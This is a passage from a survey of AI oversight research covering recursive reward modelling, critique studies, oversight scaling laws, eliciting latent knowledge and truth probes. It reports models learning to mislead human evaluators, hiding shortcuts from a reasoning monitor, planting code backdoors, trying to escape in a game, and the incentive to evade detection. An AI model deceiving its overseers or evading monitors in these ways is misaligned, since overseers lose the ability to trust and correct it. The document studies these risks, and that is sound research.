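| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 13% | No useful bound (the formula exceeds 100%) |

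The induction works for any number of levels if c is below 1, so that each level corrects some of the errors it receives. When c is 0.5, the error rate never exceeds 2%. When c is above 1, a small mistake in the first assistant can ruin everything built on it. Leike and colleagues suggest ways to dampen errors, such as using several agents together or training agents to look for mistakes, but they do not show that c would be below 1.

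A series of levels can also fail by chance. If each level has a 95% chance of being sound given that the one before it was, the chance that ten levels are all sound is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To reach 95% for all ten, each level would need a 99.5% chance. A later level might repair an earlier failure, but a user who relies on the faulty assistant may be unable to notice the failure.

Adding critics helps only as far as their mistakes differ. Suppose three critics each miss 20% of flaws. If their misses are independent, only 0.2³, or 0.8%, of flaws get past all three. If they all miss the same flaws, 20% still get past. The middle column below shows a mixed case, in which 5% of flaws are invisible to every critic and the critics miss the others independently.

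| Critics | Missed if independent | Missed if 5% are invisible to all | Missed if the blind spot is fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.4% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.4% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.0% | 20% |

Adding critics never brings the middle column below 5%. A developer who measured only how often each critic misses a flaw could not tell which column applied, because the first row is the same in all three. Leike and colleagues mention that their agents might share parameters or even be copies of one model, which would make shared blind spots more likely. Training also makes shared blind spots more harmful because, as with the test suite, the surviving flaws will increasingly be ones that no critic can detect.

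### Experiments with critiques

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested a simple form of assistance in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They asked people to find faults in short summaries of texts, and gave some of these people eight critiques written by a model. Some summaries contained a hard-to-detect flaw that their writers had planted. People found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% of the time without them. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even of their own summaries, which were harder to fault.

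The researchers also compared how well a model could tell that an answer was flawed with how well it could say what the flaw was. They found no clear trend of models getting better at describing flaws relative to detecting them as the models grew. In a recursive scheme, the user doesn't learn about a flaw that an assistant detects but doesn't state. These models had learned to write critiques by imitating people, so the gap may be different in models trained in other ways.

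Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested recursion more directly in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. They hypothesised that judging a critique is easier than writing one, that judging a judgement of a critique is easier still, and so on. They recruited 32 graduates to answer multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations, with 64 questions in each subject. Some people answered a question alone. Others saw two such answers with the reasoning behind them, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. Still others also saw two of these critiques. The last column of the table shows how often the majority was right when five people answered alone, which takes about as much total work as one critique of critiques.

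| Subject | Alone | Critique | Critique of critiques | Majority of five alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 55.8% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 81.8% |
| Chinese | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 79.7% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% |
| Civil service | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 83.6% |

Accuracy rose at every level, but much of the rise came from putting more people on each question. The gain over a majority vote was 8.8 percentage points in mathematics and only 1.6 points, or one question out of 64, in the figure puzzles.

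These people were judging others of similar ability. In a second experiment they judged answers and critiques by two AI models, on questions that were too hard for most of them. On an English test, people answering alone were right 34.4% of the time. When shown two answers from the larger model, they were right 67.2% of the time, slightly more often than the model (65.6%). Further levels had uneven effects, and in three of the four combinations of model and subject, people were less accurate at the third level of critique than at the second.

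The researchers left out questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, because recursion could make no difference there. This is reasonable for comparing levels, but it removes the questions on which every answer shares the same mistake. A third experiment shows what can happen in such cases. The researchers used AI models as critics on questions those models often got wrong, and recorded whether the two answers at the start of the chain were right.

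| Starting answers | Gemma 2 9B: first critique | Gemma 2 9B: third level | Qwen2.5 14B: first critique | Qwen2.5 14B: third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64.3% | 92.8% | 98.4% | 98.9% |
| One right, one wrong | 42.3% | 51.1% | 55.5% | 52.3% |
| Both wrong | 13.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 1.3% |

When both starting answers were wrong, Gemma's critics recovered the right answer less often at the third level than at the first, and Qwen's hardly ever recovered it. The extra levels mostly confirmed whatever the first two answers had in common. Both models are small by the standards of 2026. Stronger models would do much better on these questions, so a relevant test for them would need questions they often get wrong.

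### Assistants that are usually right

The user gives the feedback at every level, so the scheme also depends on whether she can tell when to disagree with a good assistant. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which participants knew that an AI system's answers were usually but not always right.

In the first, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. When asked directly, the AI system got three of the four right. People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after questioning the system. They would have scored 75% by simply accepting its direct answers. Half the participants first read the system's arguments for both options. In an exploratory analysis, those people did better on the questions that the system got wrong, but their overall accuracy was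 not significantly higher.

In the second study, 106 people each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. They read the AI system's answer to each question and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, which the same system had written to help people check its answer. The assistant's role in recursive reward modelling is similar, but the list made no significant difference. People with the list scored 73% and those without it scored 74%. Both groups became more confident in the system's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong.

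Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI output. They also averaged 73%, and two of them outscored all 106 participants in the main study. That group is too small to show that the AI system did harm. The lists were also not very good, since experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points would lead a layperson in a useful direction. A better assistant might produce a better result, but a user who can't judge the answer may also be unable to judge the list.

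Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more encouraging study from 2022, in which Bowman and others found that people working with a language model beat both the model alone and people alone. On factual questions, participants did worse when they had longer conversations with the model. This suggests that some did well by giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. This strategy improves accuracy only when people know things the model doesn't, and recursive reward modelling is meant for tasks where people know less than the model.

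### Scaling laws for a ladder of overseers

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how likely a whole series of levels is to succeed. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch misbehaviour, and a more capable Houdini, which tries to get away with it. Each side has an Elo rating, as in chess. If the Guard's rating is G and Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

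1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

so a Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time.

The researchers had language models of different strengths play four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a killer among them. In Debate, a judge chooses between two answers after hearing an argument for each. In Backdoor Code, a player called Houdini hides a malicious function in a program that still passes its tests. In Wargames, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it. The researchers fitted lines showing how skill at each game rises with general ability. They then calculated how likely oversight would be to succeed if a trusted model oversaw a slightly stronger one, which then oversaw a stronger one still. Every level has to succeed, so they multiplied the probabilities of success at each level.

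With the best number of levels, and a gap of 400 points in general ability between the first Guard and the last Houdini, they estimated these chances of success:

| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time.

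Each added level makes the gaps smaller but creates another opportunity to fail. The formula shows this trade-off. Suppose the total gap is 400 points and skill at the game rises point for point with general ability. The middle column below is for a game in which equally able players have equal chances, and the right-hand column is for one whose rules favour the Guard by 400 points.

| Levels | Success at each level → at all levels, even game | Success at each level → at all levels, game that favours the Guard |
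|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% → 9% | 50% → 50% |
| 2 | 24% → 6% | 76% → 58% |
| 4 | 36% → 2% | 85% → 52% |

Recursion makes things worse in the even game and helps a little in the other, where two levels work better than four. Recursion can therefore help only when the task favours the checker, which is a measurable form of the second assumption.

The ladders are extrapolations, because the models played only single levels. Engels and colleagues note that real levels may depend on one another, which could compound errors or reduce them. They also had to instruct models to be deceptive, and most of the hidden backdoors would have been obvious to a person. The calculation also treats a stronger model as trustworthy once a weaker one has beaten it. But catching one backdoor doesn't show that a program has no others, so a win in the game is weaker evidence than the next level needs.

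One encouraging result for debate was that more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at defeating them. But Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions did not get harder as the judges improved, so the stronger judges may just have known more of the answers.

### Training against the user's approval

The experiments with critiques tested checkers on work that no one had optimised to get past them. In recursive reward modelling, the agent trains on a prediction of the user's approval, so it can be rewarded for work she approves by mistake. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this effect in ordinary reward modelling, where the user has no assistants.

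The researchers trained small language models to answer questions about a long passage, arguing for each answer, and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program. Training raised the human approval rate by 6.0 to 9.4 percentage points on the questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programs. The share of correct work barely changed.

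People were worse at spotting the models' errors after the models had been trained. With a reward model built for the reading task, the share of wrong answers that people approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. For wrong programs, the approval rate rose by 18.3 points. Although nobody had told the models to mislead anyone, the trained question-answering model invented evidence or selected it misleadingly. The programs written after training were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for.

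The study used small models and short time limits, so its result is limited. Its programming reward was also a stand-in for human approval, given to any program that passed the two easiest tests. The researchers chose this because participants mostly checked programs with a couple of simple tests of their own. The result still shows that a user's approval can rise without the work improving, and that the induction can fail at its first step, before any recursion begins.

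The natural remedy is to let assistants inspect the agent's reasoning as well as its results. This works only while the reasoning is informative, and Google found that training can make it uninformative. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of Google's models, describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which the reward also depended on the model's written reasoning because the penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to it. Dragan and Popa (2026) introduced the report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

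Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more frequent. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, open mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning made the model mention shortcuts less often.

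A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a 61% improvement while the behaviour it was meant to detect was becoming more common. If shortcuts rose by 26%, as the features that suggest them did, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. The model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so its reasoning was still of some use, but the mentions had become a worse guide to how often it took shortcuts.

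Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, explains the incentive behind results like this. Suppose that an agent gains g points by breaking a rule, loses L points if a monitor catches it, and is caught with probability p. Breaking the rule pays whenever

g > pL

If a violation gains the agent 1 point and carries a 10-point penalty with a 5% chance of detection, the expected penalty is only half a point, so training favours the violation. A 30-point penalty would reverse this, but if the agent learned to lower its chance of being caught to 3%, training would favour the violation again. Baum argues that better monitors help but don't remove the underlying problem, and that under a safe method, more training would increase safety.

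Recursive reward modelling is meant to meet this standard by improving the checker along with the agent. Its success depends on how quickly each improves. If training teaches the agent to hide flaws faster than it teaches the assistants to find them, further rounds will make the user's verdict less reliable.

### Is checking easier than producing in general?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has argued that checking is not, in general, easier than producing. For example, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. Ordinary goods can also be hard to check. A manufacturer can easily make a chair that looks solid, but a buyer who knows nothing about joints can't tell in the shop whether it will last five years, and may not even know to look at the joints.

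Defenders of the assumption can reply that overseers needn't check arbitrary work, because overseers can insist on work that comes with evidence. For example, a programmer can add a counter that visibly limits how many times each loop runs, so that anyone can see that the program stops. Leike and colleagues similarly ask for an explanation along with a yes-or-no answer. This reply is sound where the evidence settles the question, as the counter does, but an explanation in ordinary language may not settle it. In Wen, Zhong and colleagues' experiment, the question-answering model gave an argument with every answer, and training the model made people more likely to accept its arguments for wrong answers.

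Another reply is that, in practice, reviewing a research paper usually takes much less work than writing one. Leike and colleagues use peer review as an example of assistance that already works, and institutions do supervise experts whom no single manager could replace. But authors normally haven't been selected from thousands of candidates for their ability to get papers past reviewers. Scientists can also repeat an important experiment later, so a field can recover from a reviewer's mistake. An overseer who must decide today whether to install a system can't always wait for later evidence.

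The evidence also suggests that AI systems can solve some problems without being able to reliably judge solutions to them. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sinha and others in which language models often failed to refute subtly wrong solutions to programming problems that they could solve from scratch. A developer might hope to train this weakness away, and programming is a good place to try because a single input on which a program fails proves that it is wrong.

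The two sides disagree mainly about whether the tasks that are easy to check include the ones that matter most for safety. A developer who restricted AI systems to work that comes with conclusive evidence would lose many of the uses people want. She would also still need to know whether her assistants were reporting everything they had detected. An assistant trained on her approval might become a human simulator, which reports whatever she would have concluded anyway, and she could not discover this by asking it for another report.

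## Eliciting latent knowledge: honest answers and answers that satisfy the evaluator

Debate and recursive reward modelling both try to help a human judge reach the right verdict. Work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) starts from cases where the judge will reach the wrong verdict even though an AI system has the information that would correct her. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They assume that an answer can be true even if the judge can't verify it, and ask whether developers could still train the system to tell her what it knows.

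### The SmartVault

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the running example of the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond with many sensors and moving parts. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera, but an AI system operates the machinery because she can't. The system contains a predictor, a model that takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

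Suppose one sequence of actions stops a robber at the door, while another lets him put a photograph in front of the camera and walk off with the diamond. Both produce a video of a diamond on its pedestal, so the search does not favor the sequence that protects it. The owner can't tell them apart by reading the actions, because they are too complicated to follow. She could install more cameras, but the search might then find plans that fool those as well, and Christiano and colleagues did not want safety to depend on whether the cameras could keep up with the search.

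The predictor can reliably predict the video only if its internal calculations account for the photograph. In that sense, it has the information that the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a reporter, an added component that reads those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" If the answer is no, the owner can reject the plan without understanding how the theft works.

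To train the reporter, people have to supply correct answers, which they can do only when they know what happened. The obvious approach is to let a weak AI system run the vault, so that any tampering is clumsy enough to see. Developers would train the reporter on these cases and hope that it keeps answering correctly when the tampering becomes too subtle for people to notice.

### Two reporters with the same training score

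To show how this hope could fail, Christiano and colleagues imagine that the predictor and the owner each reason with a Bayes net, a graph in which nodes stand for facts, arrows show which facts depend on which, and probabilities describe how strongly. Given the values of some nodes, such as what the camera shows, one can calculate the probabilities of the other nodes' values. They argue that a method meant to work however a model reasons should not fail in such a tidy case, even though real neural networks are messier.

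The predictor's net might have a node for what is at each point in space. The owner's net might have a single node for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" and "abroad". A direct translator finds the diamond in the predictor's net and picks the matching value in the owner's net. A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what the owner would conclude from them.

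Suppose people label 10,000 training scenarios without mistakes. Both reporters score 100%, because the owner would reach the correct conclusion in every scenario. The vault then handles 1,000 new cases, of which 950 are safe and 50 involve tampering that no person could detect. If the predictor represents the tampering in all 50, the direct translator reports every case and the human simulator reports none.

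| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Training score, all 10,000 labels right | 100% | 100% |
| Training score, 100 labels predictably wrong | 99% | 100% |
| Undetectable tamperings reported later, out of 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Later answers that match the owner's own view, out of 1,000 | 950 | 1,000 |

If the owner compared the later answers with her own conclusions, the human simulator would look perfect and the direct translator's 50 warnings would look like mistakes.

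In the second row of the table, 1% of the labels contain errors that a model could predict, for instance because people always mistake a good glass copy for the diamond. The human simulator makes the same 100 mistakes and keeps its perfect score, while the direct translator answers those 100 questions truthfully and loses a point on each. Training that selects only for the score now favours the human simulator.

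Christiano and colleagues think developers could reduce such errors by penalising an answer only when people are confident that another is better, having AI critics point out how a label might be wrong, and rechecking the few labels that influence the reporter most. But the two reporters would score equally well even with perfect labels, which Christiano and colleagues consider the more fundamental obstacle.

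### Builder and breaker

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses a game to look for training strategies that favour honest answers over answers that only satisfy the evaluator. A builder proposes a strategy, and a breaker describes a possible world in which it would produce a bad reporter. The builder can object that this world is impossible or that training would go differently there. If the objection fails, the builder needs a new strategy. The breaker has to show that the model understands the question and knows the right answer, and that the reporter's answer is plainly wrong. This excludes borderline cases, such as a thief who replaces the diamond's atoms one by one over many years.

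A single counterexample defeats a strategy, however unlikely the world it describes, so a strategy that loses the game might still work in practice. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses this standard because a method that works on present systems might fail soon after systems surpass people, leaving no time to develop another.

One strategy is to get labels from somebody who knows more than the observer. A trusted operator runs the vault, tries to fool the people watching and then says what really happened. If people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software and the operator exploits one of them, an observer who checks only three others sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer therefore gives the wrong answer and is penalised. The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a person who checks all 100. This reporter matches the operator's labels, but it will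 miss an attack that relies on physics no human knows.

The builder could then use debate or recursive reward modelling to teach people the missing physics. Christiano and colleagues assume the best case for these methods, in which the AI assistants honestly explain everything they can with the available computing power. Even so, training a network to predict something may take much less computation than training one to explain it. For example, a future system might learn to predict how proteins fold with far less computation than it would need to also learn to explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The predictor would then use facts that people and their assistants had not reached, and a reporter that simulated these well-informed people would pass every test and still miss some tampering. If this is right, the owner could lose her diamond even if debate and recursive reward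 modelling worked exactly as intended.

Other strategies focus on how a reporter computes its answers. Developers might penalise computing time, because a human simulator has to redo the owner's reasoning, while a direct translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. But if the predictor's net has ten trillion nodes, looking things up could take longer than simulating a person. A refinement also penalises the reporter for the part of the predictor's computation that it relies on. The predictor can compute that a theft happens before it computes what the camera will show afterwards, so an honest reporter could often answer sooner than a human simulator.

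The breaker replies with the case of a careful robber. He first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and he will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once he has tampered with the camera, it is clear that the owner will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet clear whether the robber will steal it. A reporter under pressure to stop early does best by answering "safe" at that point.

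In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered the public prizes for proposals to solve ELK. *Prizes for ELK proposals* doubted that better data alone could solve the problem and suggested that training would probably have to depend on a model's internal structure. According to *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 of them between $5,000 and $20,000 each. To win, a proposal only had to survive the counterexamples already on ARC's list, and ARC found new counterexamples to the winning proposals.

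One winner proposed to penalise abrupt changes of answer. For example, a robber might raise a screen showing a film of the intact room. He takes one second on his first attempt and halves his time on each later one, so that by the tenth he is too fast for the camera to catch. A human simulator says that the diamond is gone in the first nine cases and safe in the tenth, although the ninth and tenth robberies are almost identical. A direct translator's answers hardly change. To use this difference, developers need to measure how similar two situations are, and the natural way is to compare the predictor's internal states. But a predictor might store its beliefs as something like sentences, in which adding the word "not" barely changes the state but greatly changes what it describes. The direct translator's answers would then change abruptly, and the penalty would fall on it instead.

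Several winners suggested training a series of gradually stronger predictors and adjusting the reporter a little each time. Direct translation may well be the simplest way to read a weak predictor, and preserving it might always take a smaller change than switching to simulating a person. The Alignment Research Center notes that many machine learning researchers are optimistic about honesty for a similar reason. Its counterexample is a predictor that later acquires a second, quite different way of modelling the world, which at first has little influence on its predictions. The reporter needs a new translation for this part, and simulating a person may be simpler. Whether the reporter is honest about a fact could then depend on where the predictor stores it.

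In the 2021 report, Christiano put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50% and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

### Truthful answers and honest answers

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem mathematically using causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and rewards. One diagram describes the world, and another describes the agent's beliefs about it. "Agent" here includes systems that only answer questions.

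An answer about a variable Y is truthful if it gives Y's actual value. An answer y is honest if the agent considers no other value more likely:

Pr(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | what the agent observes), for every possible value ŷ

where Pr stands for the agent's own probabilities. Their example is a football referee who relies on linesmen to tell him whether a player is offside. If the linesmen are right 99% of the time and he repeats one of their rare mistakes, he is honest but his call isn't truthful. Another referee has perfect linesmen, but wrongly believes that somebody has bribed them and overrules a correct report. He is honest too.

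This kind of honesty is not enough for the vault's owner. If the predictor assigns tampering a 49% chance, "no tampering" is the honest answer, and an owner who hears only that will carry out a plan with an almost even chance of losing the diamond. Friedl and colleagues defined honesty by the best guess because language models mostly assert things without giving probabilities. They note that the definition would have to change if the question asked for a probability.

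They prove that honest and truthful answers coincide under two conditions. First, the agent's observations must be enough for anyone with a perfect model of the world to be certain of the answer. Second, the agent must be capable enough to choose nearly optimally however conditions change. An earlier theorem of Richens and Everitt shows that such an agent has a nearly correct model of the world, so its best guess is the truth. The result holds for almost all environments with one decision and one reward, provided that the best decision depends on the state of the world and that the decision affects only the reward. The referee with 99% reliable linesmen fails the first condition, however skilled he is.

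Where developers can tell which answers are true, they can therefore encourage honesty by rewarding those answers. This works even for the referee, who does best by giving his best guess if he is rewarded for correct calls. But for the questions that matter in ELK, developers can't tell which answers are true, so the reward has to come from an evaluator's opinion.

### What the impossibility theorems exclude

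In the two negative theorems, an evaluator forms a best guess about the answer and rewards the agent for matching it. An agent that always reports what the evaluator would conclude is an evaluation simulator, a more general form of the human simulator.

If the evaluator makes learnable errors during training, every fully capable agent is an evaluation simulator. An error is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. Random typing mistakes in 1% of labels aren't learnable, because the true answer is still the most likely label in each case. Suppose the agent can recognise a glass copy of a diamond. If the copy fools the labellers 40% of the time, the error isn't learnable, because calling the copy glass still earns more reward on average. If it fools them 60% of the time, an optimal agent calls it a diamond, because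 that earns more.

The theorem applies only to agents that achieve the maximum score. The direct translator in the table scores 99%, so the theorem does not rule out a strategy that gives up the remaining 1% for some other advantage, such as a simpler reporter. Christiano and colleagues expected that a training method that really favours honest reporters would tolerate a small share of wrong labels.

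The other theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other circumstances. Even then, a training strategy that is indifferent between fully capable agents may produce the evaluation simulator. The proof compares a reward for telling the truth with a reward for agreeing with the evaluator. As long as the evaluator is right, the same behaviour earns both, so the training data cannot show which of the two goals an agent has learned.

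This result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all its developers know, it might produce either. Given that assumption, it follows almost immediately that the strategy might produce the simulator. The result is informative because the simulator gets a perfect score, so developers can't use the score to rule it out. The theorem doesn't cover strategies that favour honest agents by some further means, such as penalising computation or inspecting the model's internal activity.

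The theorem also rules out only certainty, so a method that produced an honest agent 999 times in 1,000 would be compatible with it. Developers may even be using such a method already without knowing it, because ordinary training could favour direct translation for reasons nobody has identified. In that case they would be right to trust their reporter, but they would have no way to justify doing so.

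Finally, the theorems assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, and that every question picks out one of them. The 2021 report calls the failure of this assumption ontology mismatch and treats it as a central difficulty. In one of its examples, people who think that a vapour called miasma causes flu question an AI system that thinks in terms of viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, "Was there miasma?" has no clear honest answer, although the system should say no if somebody poisoned them. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what honesty would mean for a question that matches nothing in the agent's model. Their negative results therefore hold even in the easier case where the agent and the developers share concepts, but their theorem equating honesty with truthfulness may not apply to a system whose concepts are very different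 from the developers'.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to separate honest answers from answers that satisfy the evaluator by changing the training data. They would label most text as a record of what somebody claimed, and present a statement as fact only if it came from a direct measurement, a computation or a proof. "The owner believes that the diamond is safe" and "the diamond is safe" would then be separate statements with separate probabilities. A model trained to explain all the data would treat people's opinions as evidence about the world, and nobody would reward it for agreeing with them.

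This removes the incentive to please an evaluator, but the model still has to connect the words "the diamond is safe" with the diamond itself, rather than with whatever would convince people of it. Bengio and colleagues write that the meaning has to come from the wider pattern of evidence, not the wording alone. They state requirements for the system that would sort the data but don't give a finished algorithm. They also prove that, under assumptions about training, a predictor whose errors combine to cause serious harm is unlikely to emerge. But they measure harm by the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach from the same data, and that reasoner could also miss a new kind of tampering if the data contained no sign of it.

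### Could anyone recognise a solution?

Suppose a developer believes she has trained a direct translator. She can test it on questions with known answers, but a human simulator would also pass. She can stage tampering that only she knows about, but a reporter that simulates someone as well informed as she is would pass that test too. She can also wait for inspectors to visit the vault. If they uncover 40 of the 50 tamperings, and the reporter had flagged all 40, it was not simulating people who had seen only the video. But it might have been predicting what inspectors would find, and she can't check its answers about the other ten. ARC's contest rules explicitly allowed for tampering so complete that no later action would reveal it.

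Some tests of a reporter don't require knowing the right answers. Christiano and colleagues consider an innocent-looking action, such as repeatedly reading one part of the computer's memory, that helps to corrupt the camera feed. In an example with 1,000 cases of this action, the robber succeeds unless the vault stops him. The predictor gives tampering in 490 cases and a successful defence in 10, so the camera shows a diamond in about 495. People don't know about the corruption and consider tampering and successful defence equally rare. A human simulator therefore attributes about half of those 495 cases to each, and hardly ever to both. At those rates, unrelated events would coincide in about 60 cases. If the reporter's answers almost never include both, someone could suspect that it is inferring causes from the video, as a person would. A direct translator would report about 490 tamperings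 and 10 defences, with both in about five cases, as expected for unrelated events.

A reporter trained to pass this test could learn to adjust its answers until the suspicious pattern disappeared. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way to cheat always exists, since otherwise consistency alone would establish the truth. But they think it quite possible that some test would make cheating take more computation than honesty, so a penalty on computation would favour the direct translator. A developer could then rely on an argument that lying takes more computation, without having to confirm the answers. Other people could examine that argument.

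*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also suggests that people might recognise a correct translation once they had it. Suppose that aliens gave us the program that simulates our universe and a way to run it and watch ourselves in it. Discovering its rules unaided might take tens of thousands of years, but matching parts of the program to familiar things might take only a few years, and the right match could be obvious. The report still seeks an explicit procedure for telling a right match from a wrong one. Its favoured idea is to examine why a reporter's answers are consistent with each other. A direct translator's answers are consistent because the predictor's model of the world is, while a human simulator's are consistent because it searches for a story that people would find coherent. The report acknowledges that it doesn't yet have a precise definition of such a "reason".

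Even inspecting the predictor's internals might not show whether an answer is honest. *Two challenges for ELK* points out that it is hard to distinguish a model's beliefs from the other things it represents. A model that predicts people well probably represents both where the diamond is and what they believe about it, and the two agree whenever people are right.

An overseer could benefit from an honest reporter without knowing which one it was. Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters in different ways and reject a plan if any of them reported tampering. A false alarm would make the owner reject a good plan, but she would lose the diamond only if every reporter missed the theft. As with the critics in recursive reward modelling, extra reporters help only if they don't all share a blind spot. The scheme also requires that nobody train the reporters to raise alarms, because an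 alarm would then no longer be a sign of honesty.

Later work by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) looks for explanations of why a model makes a particular prediction. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* returns to the vault example and tries to distinguish cases where the model predicts that the diamond will stay from cases where it predicts that somebody will tamper with the cameras. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director says it now aims to find mechanistic explanations of how neural networks behave and use them to detect misalignment.

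## Reading a model's knowledge from its internal activity

The reporter that Christiano, Cotra and Xu wanted for the vault would answer questions by reading a predictor's internal calculations. Researchers have built much simpler versions for language models. As a model processes text, each layer of its network represents every word, or part of a word, as a list of numbers called activations, typically several thousand long. Developers reward a model for its answers and may reward false ones by mistake. The model may then learn to give the answers its evaluator prefers, but still represent the facts internally for other purposes. If so, some pattern in the activations might show what is true even when the model's answer is false.

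### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads activations. Researchers build one in four steps:

1. They collect statements whose truth they already know, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", and label them true or false.
2. They run each statement through the model and record the activations at its last word in one chosen layer. By then the model has read the whole statement.
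3. They fit a direction, which gives each number in the activations a weight, so that the weighted sum tends to be high for true statements and low for false ones.
4. They compute the same weighted sum for a new statement, and a high score counts as "true".

The simplest way to get the weights is to subtract the average activations for the false statements from the average for the true ones. Suppose each statement produced only two activations, averaging (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 2) for false ones. The weights would be (2, −1), and the point halfway between the averages would score 2.5. A new statement with activations (2.5, 1) scores 4, which is above 2.5, so the probe classifies it as true.

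Researchers usually grade probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested whether probes pick up something the model has learned. They fitted four kinds of probe to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, using statements about animals. All four scored 1.0 on the trained model, but between 0.50 and 0.58 on a copy with random weights.

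Bao and colleagues then trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions. A probe that had only learned to recognise familiar pairings, such as Paris with France, would also score "Paris is not in France" highly. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, an older and weaker model. They succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B and on all six with the instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-70B. Bao and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency comes from the weaker models, not the probes. But they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, and the negated statements were about the same facts as the training statements.

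### Finding a direction without labels

A probe fitted to labels can learn the labellers' mistakes. In 2022 Burns and others proposed contrast-consistent search, which uses almost no labels. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) describe and test it in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. The method shows the model both a statement and its negation, and looks for a direction that assigns them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ adding up to one. Giving every statement a probability of 0.5 would satisfy this, so a further term rewards confidence. The search minimises the average, over many pairs, of

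(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

A direction that perfectly tracked the truth would score zero, the best possible result. A direction that tracked what an evaluator would say would also score zero, provided that she always accepts either the statement or its negation and rejects the other. A human simulator would therefore pass the test as easily as a direct translator. Farquhar and others objected in 2023 that such methods may find any prominent feature, even one unrelated to knowledge. The method also does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so researchers use labelled examples to settle that.

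### Models trained to give two answers

To test probes on a model whose answers are wrong, researchers need to know that the model could have answered correctly. Mallen and colleagues arranged this by training eight open models on each of 12 sets of binary questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. These models answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and make a systematic mistake when the name Bob appears. In the addition questions, for example, a model prompted with Bob accepts a sum only when its first digit is one too high, so it accepts 12 + 34 = 56.

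The researchers trained probes only on Alice's prompts, where the correct answer and the model's answer are the same, so a probe could have learned to predict either. On Bob's prompts the two answers differ, and probes in the middle layers mostly still predicted the correct one. Probes in later layers sometimes predicted the model's answer instead.

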